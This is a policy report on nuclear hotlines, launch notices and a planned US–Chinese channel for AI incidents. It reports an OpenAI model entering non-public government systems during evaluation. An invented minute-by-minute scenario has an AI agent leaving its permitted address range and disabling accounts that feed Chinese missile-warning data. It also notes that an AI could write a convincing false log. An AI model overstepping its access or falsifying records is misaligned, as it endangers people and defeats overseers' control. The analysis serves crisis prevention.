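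CATALINK is meant to address distrust by making all its code public and letting each state build its own devices from parts it chooses, so engineers in Moscow or Beijing would not have to trust an American machine. The code should be short enough for them to understand every line, and the designers plan to prove mathematically that the hardware and software work as intended. They took inspiration from the open competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard. An American government agency ran the competition, but Belgian cryptographers won it, and people worldwide now use the standard.

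The designers also want to protect leaders from AI-generated fakes. The Puck will at first send only text, so nobody can use it to imitate a president's voice, and leaders must exchange keys in person before they can write to each other. The Institute for Security and Technology says an impostor would have to physically steal a leader's key, but that seems too confident, since a spy might instead tamper with a device or recruit one of its operators. The institute also gives PGP, a widely used encryption program, as an example of how the keys might work. Such programs usually rely on hard mathematical problems, so a breakthrough in cryptography could weaken them, though it could not weaken the one-time pads used in 1963.

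CATALINK would deliver a message "within minutes", no faster than the hotline's teleprinters did in 1967, and the recipient would still have to translate it and decide what to do. Its main advantages would be that it might survive an attack and could include several states. It would do little to prevent a repeat of 1983 and 2022, when governments had hotlines but did not use them.

The project is still at an early stage. The European Leadership Network has described it as past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *New Video Narrated by Rose Gottemoeller Spotlights "CATALINK"* (2025) calls it a blueprint. The institute has been building a prototype of the Puck and the network, and intends to let hackers attack it. In February 2026, the institute held a workshop in Geneva, announced in *Reinvigorating Crisis Communications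 in an Era of Emerging Technologies* (2026). No nuclear-armed state appears to have adopted the project, though Switzerland and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons, support it with money and diplomacy.

The Institute for Security and Technology says CATALINK needs the support of most nuclear-armed states, and ideally all of them, to become a global hotline, though it thinks even a few would benefit from using it. Interested governments would prepare to use it through a series of confidence-building measures. This preparation could be useful even if the device never carried an urgent message. Rival officials would have to agree on who may write to whom, and could practise getting a message from the device to the leader, which the Americans had to improvise on the first morning of the 1967 war.

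## Routine notices of launches and accidents

Leaders rarely use hotlines, but since 1988 officials in Washington and Moscow have exchanged tens of thousands of routine notices about missile tests, bomber flights and the dismantling of weapons.

### What the agreements of 1971, 1987 and 1988 require

American and Soviet negotiators wrote the Accident Measures Agreement of September 1971 alongside talks about limiting strategic weapons. The text in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* requires each government to tell the other "immediately" about an accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each must do the same if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications.

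The 1971 clause on interference would cover an AI system that broke into a missile-warning network. But a government has to send this notice only if it thinks the interference could lead to war, and doing so would reveal a weakness in its defences to the most likely culprit.

The 1971 agreement also requires advance notice of missile launches, but only those that leave the country's own territory in the direction of the other party. It does not specify how far in advance. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea added warnings to ships and aircraft. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), governments issue these warnings three to five days ahead, and the warnings mark a danger area but need not mention a missile. A test within the Soviet Union still required no notice.

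The launch notification agreement of May 1988 closed this gap by covering every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. The launching country must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land (U.S. State Department, *Agreement on Notifications of Launches*). The notice is valid for four days, and the country does not have to report a cancellation or a delay within that period.

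A notice of a submarine launch only has to name the sea or quarter of an ocean where the launch will take place. The launching country also decides how large an impact area to declare. A notice can therefore reassure the other side without helping it find the submarine.

Negotiators had drafted these rules as part of START, a much larger treaty on strategic weapons. In May 1988, the United States suggested signing them separately. The foreign ministers did so later that month, three years before START was signed.

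The 1987 agreement created the centres that carry these messages. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed centres that would also discuss nuclear doctrine and stay in contact during a nuclear terrorist incident. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. The final agreement gave the centres no role in managing crises.

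Under the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, each country runs a centre in its own capital with its own staff. They use agreed formats, write in their own languages, and meet at least once a year. At first they communicated by fax over satellite links, using encryption keys that each country delivered on floppy disks through its embassy.

| Event | Agreement | Content of the notice | Deadline | Channel |
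|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon | 1971 | No set content | Immediately | Mainly the hotline |
| Unidentified object on warning sensors, or interference with them | 1971 | No set content | Immediately | Mainly the hotline |
| Launch beyond national territory towards the other country | 1971 | No set content | In advance | The centres, since 1988 |
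| Any launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | 1988 | Date, launch area, impact area | At least 24 hours ahead | The centres |

### From the launch site to the duty officer

If Russia plans to test a missile from a submarine, the Russian centre, which is part of the defence ministry, fills in the agreed form and sends it to Washington. It appears on a screen in a windowless room on the fifth floor of the State Department. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) describes a handful of officers on duty there, two backup sites, and links by both satellite and undersea cable.

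An officer translates the notice and passes it to the agencies that need it. The U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012) describes this work as running 24 hours a day. Senior officials don't have to approve each message, because the two governments have agreed on the format and purpose in advance.

The notice should ultimately reach whoever watches for missile launches. If a missile launches from the expected sea within the four days and heads for the declared impact area, the notice gives that officer a possible innocent explanation, though not proof of it. Alberque and colleagues point out that a similar agreement between India and Pakistan allows several launches in one period, which could feed fears of a surprise attack disguised as a test.

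The centres can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, and the attack on the Pentagon had cut the military link to Moscow. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the risk reduction centre to tell the Russians that the alert was "not directed at Russia", though they might well have worked this out from the television news. The centre's line still worked, and its staff knew how to use it because they tested it every two hours.

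### How many messages, and what is left

The two centres had exchanged 1,800 messages by the end of 1988, almost all of them about the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. By its tenth anniversary, the American centre had handled 15,000 notices under nearly 20 agreements, some of them with other countries. New START alone produced more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and 2023, on matters such as bomber flights, inspections and the destruction of old weapons.

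Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained yearly figures from the American centre's director:

| Year | New START notices from Russia | New START notices from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did not reduce this traffic. The American centre handled roughly 6,300 notices in 2017 and 5,000 in 2022, including messages to and from other countries. At least half were about conventional forces in Europe. The figures do not list launch notices under the 1988 agreement separately. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that the number of messages does not show how much the centres reduce the risk of war, because that depends on who reads the messages and how those readers react.

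Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending its own notices that June. American officials told Hammer they expected Russian notices to fall below 10 per cent of their 2019 level. Neither government appears to have published a count since.

The 1988 agreement does not depend on New START and remained in force when the treaty expired in February 2026. A 1989 agreement to announce major exercises with heavy bombers at least 14 days ahead also remained in force. Russia gave notice in 2024 even before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Alberque and colleagues infer that both countries still comply, because neither has accused the other of stopping. This is weak evidence because most of the record is confidential, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Russian officials have reaffirmed their commitment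 to launch notices. It also reports that the United States has proposed extending the notices to all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but no agreement has been reached so far.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

In January 1995, Norway launched a rocket after giving notice, and it still took the Russian radar crews by surprise.

On 21 December 1994, the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo that scientists would launch three rockets from the island of Andøya. One was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Depending on conditions, the launch could take place on any morning between 15 January and 10 February, a window of 27 days, compared with four under the American–Soviet agreement. The letter listed the areas where the stages would fall, so that ships could avoid them. It said that no reply was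 necessary, so Norway had no way of knowing whether anyone in Moscow had read it.

The rocket took off on 25 January and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Andøya had launched more than 600 rockets before, but none as large. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say the notice reached the Russian foreign ministry but not the defence ministry, for reasons still unknown. The Nuclear Museum suspects that a bureaucratic error kept it from reaching officials in Russia at all.

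According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the radar operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A duty general passed the alert to the highest levels, perhaps fearing that a single missile could explode at high altitude and disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", a portable command terminal, for the first time.

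Experts disagree widely about how close Russia came to launching its missiles. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects their accounts. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA officer, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, believes senior officers told Yeltsin he had to launch. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, accepts that the alert reached the nuclear briefcase but says it ended within minutes and reportedly never reached the missile crews. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, rated the danger "3 out of 10".

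Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase that day. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the device to him the next day. Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate, since the war in Chechnya was making the Russian army look weak.

Even with the briefcase open, Yeltsin and his commanders could at most have sent a "preliminary command". This makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order, but the General Staff would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil before transmitting one. No account suggests that they sent the preliminary command.

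Podvig's case is more convincing than Pry's because it rests on how the system worked rather than on a politician's boast, but it isn't conclusive. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Russia never officially disclosed the details, and officers do not always follow procedure. A similar mistake might be more dangerous now. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that missiles are on their way, though Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed.

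The notice contained enough information but failed to reach the right people, either inside Russia or on its way there. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have reached them if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian risk reduction centre. That is plausible, since the centre is part of the defence ministry. Washington could also have sent a voluntary notice through its own centre, because American scientists took part in the project.

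But the notice would still have had to get from the ministry to the radar crews, and several headquarters stood between the crews and the General Staff. Someone has to remember to send a notice down this chain, although some alarms apparently go up it automatically. The two-hourly tests do not cover this stage, just as years of hotline tests had not covered the link between the Pentagon and President Johnson. A better test would be to ask a radar crew occasionally which launches it expects that week.

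### The joint warning centre that never opened

In September 1998, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share what their warning systems detected, possibly in a centre where Russian and American officers would work side by side. In such a centre, a Russian officer who saw a strange rocket could have asked an American colleague what the American satellites showed.

The American and Russian governments signed a memorandum in June 2000 to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. It would have had 16 American staff, 19 Russian staff and 62 Russian support workers, and stayed open day and night. For each missile, it would have reported the general type, the time, place and direction of launch, and the time and place of impact. The first phase covered the two countries' long-range missiles. Later phases would have added shorter-range missiles and some launches by other countries. In December 2000,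 the governments also agreed to give notice before and after most launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets.

Talks on putting this into practice stalled in 2001. The new George W. Bush administration cared more about missile defence, and the governments could not agree on who would pay, who would be liable for damage, or how to handle taxes. Russia also refused to start the new notices while the United States was working on missile defences with NATO in Europe. The Obama administration revived the talks, but the governments gave up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

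Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. The two governments also wanted different things. Russia hoped that more openness about launches would reduce American interest in missile defence, and lost interest when it did not. Still, the 1988 agreement has survived far worse relations than those that stopped the joint centre, which supports the conclusion that modest agreements last.

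Under the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, about 150 states have promised to announce their missile and space launches. The United States sent no notices until 2010 because it was waiting for the more ambitious joint centre. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, partly because the United States had sent none.

### Whether notices could work for AI

Launch notices work because they have a clear trigger, a fixed format and trained staff, and because the other side would usually detect the launch anyway. AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

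A missile launch is a clear trigger for a notice, but AI has few equally clear triggers. Governments could agree to announce every training run above a certain amount of computing power. The notice would give the run's date and size, but not whether the finished model could find mobile missile launchers. It is even harder to define a trigger for an ability that improves gradually.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that a workshop of AI developers and security experts could not agree on what should count as an "incident". The American–Chinese channel of 2026 has no public thresholds either. Even a clear definition can leave out important events. India and Pakistan must announce ballistic missile tests 72 hours ahead, but their agreement does not cover cruise missiles, such as the one India fired into Pakistan by mistake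 in 2022.

Notices of cyber incidents are the closest precedent. Since 2013, the United States and Russia have had an arrangement to exchange them through the risk reduction centres, and European governments and their partners have a similar one. From 2017 to 2022, the American centre handled 26 cyber notices under both arrangements, compared with nearly 13,000 notices under New START. The comparison is not entirely fair, because New START required reports on everyday matters. But there were far more than 26 serious cyber incidents in those six years, which suggests that governments seldom report an embarrassing event when they can decide whether it qualifies.

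A fixed format would be much easier to agree on. An AI incident form could record when the system began to misbehave, which networks it reached, whether its operators have stopped it, and whom to call. Like a submarine launch notice, it could leave out sensitive details, such as which model was involved. The existing centres could provide translators and a line that works at night, but they would also need someone on call at each AI company.

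The last condition distinguishes abilities from accidents. A country about to launch a missile has a good reason to announce it, since the other side will probably see the launch and may fear an attack. The other side can then check the notice against the flight. A training run produces no flash for a rival to see, and the rival may not notice when a model learns to find submarines, so a government loses nothing by keeping quiet.

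An AI system that breaks into a foreign network is more like a missile launch. The victim may discover the intrusion, which gives the responsible government a reason to explain it first. The victim can compare the times and networks in the notice with its own records. But it cannot check the most important claim, that nobody intended the intrusion, and a government whose spies had been caught could send the same notice.

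Shoker and colleagues describe a workshop that OpenAI hosted with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants suggested a shared database of AI incidents that affect international security, focused on unusual weaknesses and unexpected behaviour in models. They did not settle why companies would take part, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. Other industries use anonymous reports, trusted third parties and security audits. AI companies could start with informal meetings.

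A database of accident reports could make accidents rarer, but it would do little to explain one in progress. A company can remove its name from a report and still teach others how the failure occurred. But a general who has just found an intruder in a command network needs to know immediately who is responsible. AI developers could therefore run the database among themselves, while urgent notices would have to come from a government.

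The recipient also has to trust the notice over a warning system that contradicts it. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its Aegis combat system had first identified the plane as a military aircraft. Shoker and colleagues recount that the commander of a nearby American ship had correctly identified it as civilian, but did not tell the *Vincennes* because he trusted the more advanced system over his own judgement. An officer with a valid launch notice could make the same mistake if an AI warning system labelled the launch an attack. Designers should feed the notices directly into the system and have it show the officer whether it has taken them into account.

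## American–Chinese crisis lines and the channel for AI incidents

The main problem with crisis lines between the United States and China has been unanswered calls, and a notice about an AI accident is useless if nobody receives it. The presidents have had a direct line since 1998 and the defence ministries since 2008, but American officials have repeatedly failed to get an answer. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

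### The collision of 2001 and the balloon of 2023

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance plane collided over the South China Sea, about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission, and Chinese soldiers detained them. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, but even he struggled for many hours to reach anyone in authority. Neither president is known to have used the direct line between them. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China released the crew after 11 days, when the United States delivered a letter saying it was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

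In early February 2023, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said the wind had blown a civilian weather airship off course. American officials said it was a spy balloon, and on 4 February a fighter shot it down off South Carolina. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, but China declined the call.

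China said the balloon had gone off course by accident, and part of its explanation was probably true. American officials still think the balloon carried surveillance equipment, but General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, later said that high winds had probably pushed it off its path. If a government lies about what a machine is for but tells the truth about how it went astray, a rival that discovers the lie will probably disbelieve the rest too.

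In the Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies doubts that the existing military hotline is much use. Baptista and Chen summarise her explanation that the calls went unanswered because the Chinese hierarchy gives junior officers no room to take the initiative with Americans, and nobody in the system wants to communicate until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

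This explanation fits 2001 better than 2023. In 2001, Beijing was silent before it seemed to have decided anything. In 2023, the Chinese defence ministry soon said it had declined the call because the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere for talks, which suggests a decision rather than a delay. Giving a duty officer standing permission to accept messages might prevent the delay, but no procedure can stop leaders from refusing a call to show displeasure. A written message would arrive even if the minister did not want to talk.

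Contact has improved since then. China cut off several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore them. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers from the two countries discussed safety at sea and in the air in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai that November. A separate working group on preventing crises and communicating during them held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on the same subject.

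All of these meetings took place in calm periods, between officers who had permission to attend, so they are weak evidence that anyone would answer a call at night about an incident Beijing did not yet understand. The false intelligence report of spring 2026, which nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, would have been a good occasion for a call. But when reporters asked about it in September, China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). That answer may be true, or it may be a standard diplomatic response.

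### The proposals of Sisson and Jiang

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals for keeping AI incidents from turning into wars. Both were participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

Sisson proposed that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might be unable to tell the resulting attack from one the rival had ordered.

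Jiang would forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Jiang would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang wants the two governments to share a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

Officials could use "human control" to describe three different ways of operating a cyber weapon. A general might approve every action the weapon takes, or approve a mission once and let the software choose its own route and targets for a month. The software might also act by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. If the American and Chinese governments meant different arrangements, each might see the other's normal practice as a broken promise.

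Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worries about automated exchanges in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, the other country interprets the response as an attack, and retaliation follows before anyone understands what happened. Either government could use the hotline to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

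Sisson's rule would make such attacks rarer, but it could also make an accident more awkward to admit. An American AI system might enter a Chinese command network by itself after both governments had promised that only humans would start attacks on NC3. An American official who reported this would be admitting that the United States had failed to keep its promise, and might stay silent instead. The agreement should therefore treat a prompt report of a malfunction as compliance, just as some airlines do not punish pilots for reporting their own mistakes.

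The rule would also permit attacks on NC3 that a human ordered. A ban on those attacks would be more valuable, but neither government could check the other's compliance, and both probably want to keep the option of ordering them.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Baptista and Chen point out that China has an obvious office to handle them, because the foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control covers AI as well as nuclear weapons and missiles. In the United States, responsibility is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

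### From Lima to Washington

Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only the final decision, so it does not rule out using AI to identify incoming missiles, recommend a response or attack the other side's command network. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that the statement was an important point of agreement, even though both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

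The Trump administration raised the subject through trade talks. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, for eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the alert system there and that the talks did not cover export controls on chips. Leaving them out was sensible, since a dispute over chips could have ended the proposal.

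Huxiu's commentator thinks the Chinese ship incident prompted the agreement, because CNN broke the story only two days before the meeting in New York. However, on 17 September, a day before CNN's report, Baptista and Chen had already mentioned planned government talks on AI. The incident itself might still have influenced American officials, who had known about it since spring.

The announcement came at the end of Xi's state visit, on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. In them, the governments announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said both sides agreed to use this term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super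 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout.

The difference in names is probably harmless as long as everyone knows that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But an official who took the term literally might think the channel was only for systems far beyond human ability, and not for a fairly ordinary program that had entered a network it wasn't supposed to.

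Lonergan adds that both governments fear AI could cause a military miscalculation, but China also sees AI as a possible threat to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in September referred to jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI". If an American chatbot spread embarrassing stories about Chinese leaders, Beijing might therefore consider it a serious incident, while Washington would call it free speech. Many such complaints would make the channel less suitable for urgent messages about a command network.

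### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement, one in which humans are involved in "any military decisions" and another in which "no major military operation" starts without a human being involved.

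The first version is far broader than the Lima statement, since it covers all military decisions, not just nuclear use. But involvement is a weaker requirement than control, because an officer who switched on a system last month was involved in whatever it does today. If the second version is correct, the agreement does not cover smaller operations, which include most cyber operations.

The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in control of military AI appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Thorbecke adds that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Neither side has explained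 how the understanding will work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the governments had not announced a separate date. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Huxiu had named Shenzhen as the venue, so the governments may count either the leaders' conversation there or a quiet staff meeting as the promised exchange. Neither government appears to have announced such a meeting or published any result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

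The round would have been the second, since China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations took place during the September talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two countries had also held official AI talks under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, but those had no follow-up of their own.

| Question | American account | Chinese account |
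|---|---|---|
| What is the dialogue about? | "Super intelligence" | AI |
| When is the next round? | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| What is on the agenda? | Checks before release, human authority over important decisions, warnings of incidents | Risks and benefits, with no detail in the official summary |
| What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen? | Human involvement in military decisions | AI "always under human control" |
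| How does the dialogue fit into global rules? | It must not become global governance | The United Nations should be the main channel |

The last and most serious disagreement is over global governance. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson calls for upholding the UN's role as the main channel. This disagreement matters little for an emergency line between two capitals, but it could stall the dialogue that is supposed to write the line's rules.

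### Staff and thresholds

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, and Huxiu reports that no Chinese body had clearly taken it on by late September. Bessent said on 10 or 11 November that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, so it may not have been working yet. The quoted wording is from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

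The lead negotiators were a treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for the economy. They may have been the only senior officials with good enough relations to reach an agreement, but their staff deal with tariffs and banks and would not be familiar with missile-warning networks. The military working group on crisis communication is separate, and nobody has explained how the two channels relate, although an AI system that broke into a command network would concern both.

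There is also no public threshold for an alert. The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, but Huxiu identifies a dispute over who decides which incidents qualify. The country the AI system came from could use that power to withhold embarrassing incidents, and the victim could use it to demand explanations for anything. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack both shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one.

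An incident from June 2026 shows how hard it is to set a threshold for reporting AI incidents. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Had the service been Chinese, an American company's AI system would have entered a Chinese government computer without permission, though harmlessly as far as anyone knows. With a high threshold, China would be left to discover the intrusion alone and guess what it meant, but a low one might fill the channel with minor cases.

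Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives the most detailed agenda, citing a person involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations. The November round was meant to define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The last item would make reporting less voluntary, which the US government might well resist.

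Agreeing on definitions of risk could take years, so it would be better to start with a rule that needs almost no definitions: if either government learns that an AI system under its jurisdiction has entered the other's military network, it must tell the other government at once. This rule would miss many important incidents, but both militaries could apply it immediately.

### An invented incident, minute by minute

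The following incident is invented, and all its times are guesses. An American defence contractor uses an AI agent, a model that can operate computers by itself, to protect a military supply network. It is the middle of the night in Beijing.

**Minute 0.** The agent detects a criminal hacker in the supply network and traces the hacker to a rented server, where it finds stolen passwords. Its instructions let it disable accounts that the hacker uses. It uses one of the passwords to enter another network, which it wrongly classifies as the hacker's. That network serves a ground station that receives data from China's missile-warning satellites.

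**Minute 4.** The agent disables three accounts. One of them forwards the satellite data, and a screen goes blank in a Chinese command centre.

At minute 6, the duty officer reports the loss. Nuclear specialists check the ground radars and find nothing unusual. By minute 9, technicians have found logins from an American address. The officer now knows that someone in the United States has broken into a warning network and switched off part of it, which is also how a first strike might begin.

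**At minute 11**, the contractor receives an alarm because the agent has left its permitted range of addresses. An engineer stops the agent two minutes later. AI specialists can see from the agent's log what it did, but they do not recognize the names of the Chinese machines.

**At minute 20**, the contractor has called the military, and an analyst who knows Chinese warning systems recognises the ground station. If nobody with that knowledge had been on duty, the contractor might have filed a routine report the next morning.

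At minute 26, a senior American official approves a message and sends it through both the AI incident channel and the defence ministries' line, because it is unclear who is awake in Beijing. In the message, the official gives the time of the intrusion and admits that an American system was responsible. The official reports that American operators have stopped the system, that the cause is under investigation, and that American nuclear forces remain at their normal readiness. The official also reports knowing of no order for the intrusion and promises more information within 20 minutes.

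**Minute 29.** The Chinese duty officer acknowledges the message, in the optimistic version. In Freeman's version, nobody acknowledges it until the leadership has met.

At minute 45, the Americans send a list of the three accounts and the exact time the agent disabled each one. Chinese technicians compare it with their own records, restore the accounts, and get the satellite data back at minute 58.

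**At minute 95,** the Chinese side replies and asks who controls the agent, where it got the password, and whether other copies are running.

The official's choice of words at minute 26 is difficult. "Accidental" would be the most reassuring, but the Americans do not yet know whether it is true, because the hacker might have noticed the agent and planted the password to lead it into the Chinese network. "Unauthorised" is safer but could still be wrong, since a secret agency might have ordered something that the official is not cleared to know about. "Under investigation" is certainly true but sounds evasive. It would be best to describe only the cause that way and to state firmly what the official does know. If the Americans said "accidental" and had to withdraw it an hour later, the Chinese would have good reason to doubt every later message.

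The last Chinese question is the one an AI specialist would ask, because 50 copies of the same agent may all make the same mistake in the same week, whereas a person usually makes it once. The Americans could promise to stop all the copies, but this would leave 50 military networks unprotected during a dispute with China. They might instead block the agents from leaving their own networks, if somebody knows how to do so quickly without breaking them.

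The most dangerous minutes come before the hotline call. If the blank screen had been the start of an attack from submarines near the coast, the first warheads could have landed well before minute 26. The ground radars provided reassurance in time, which the hotline could not have done. In those minutes, a spare sensor or a second route for satellite data would help more than even the best message.

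The message matters over the following hours, when Chinese leaders decide whether to send missile trucks out of their garrisons, raise the alert level, or retaliate in cyberspace. It might also prevent an automatic response. If a Chinese defensive agent had traced the intrusion and started disabling American accounts at minute 10, Jiang's automated exchange would have occurred without a decision by either government.

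### Why the message might not be believed

A government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message, so China would have to judge how much more likely an honest government would be to send it than a dishonest one.

Suppose that the United States calls 90 per cent of the time after a real accident, and calls with a false story 60 per cent of the time after a deliberate intrusion. Suppose also that an honest government provides certain hard-to-fake evidence 90 per cent of the time, while a dishonest one could provide it only 5 per cent of the time. The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, to two starting estimates. Chinese officers think there is a 20 per cent chance that the intrusion was deliberate if it happens in a calm period, and a 70 per cent chance if it happens during a crisis over Taiwan.

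| What China has received | Chance it was deliberate, calm period | Chance it was deliberate, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, and too early to expect a call | 20% | 70% |
| No call, after long enough to expect one | 50% | 90% |
| A call without evidence | 14% | 61% |
| A call with evidence that is hard to fake | 1% | 11% |

A call without evidence does little in either case. During a crisis, even good evidence leaves about a one in nine chance that the incident was a deliberate attack, which is high when nuclear forces are involved. The numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold whenever lying is easy.

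The second row shows a danger of having a channel. China can infer very little from silence when there is no channel, but once there is one and both sides expect prompt calls, a missing call looks suspicious, even if the contractor just hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

This would be worse if the agent were Chinese and the network American. If Freeman's account is right, no Chinese officer could send the first message until the leadership had agreed on it. American officers who knew the channel was working would grow more suspicious with each hour of silence. China could avoid this by approving in advance a short message saying only that it is aware of an incident and is investigating.

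The list of accounts in the hypothetical incident helps technicians repair the damage, but a spy would have the same list. The agent's log and instructions are better evidence of whether anyone ordered the intrusion. However, the Americans might not want to share them because they reveal how the agent defends American networks. A capable AI system could also write a convincing false log in minutes.

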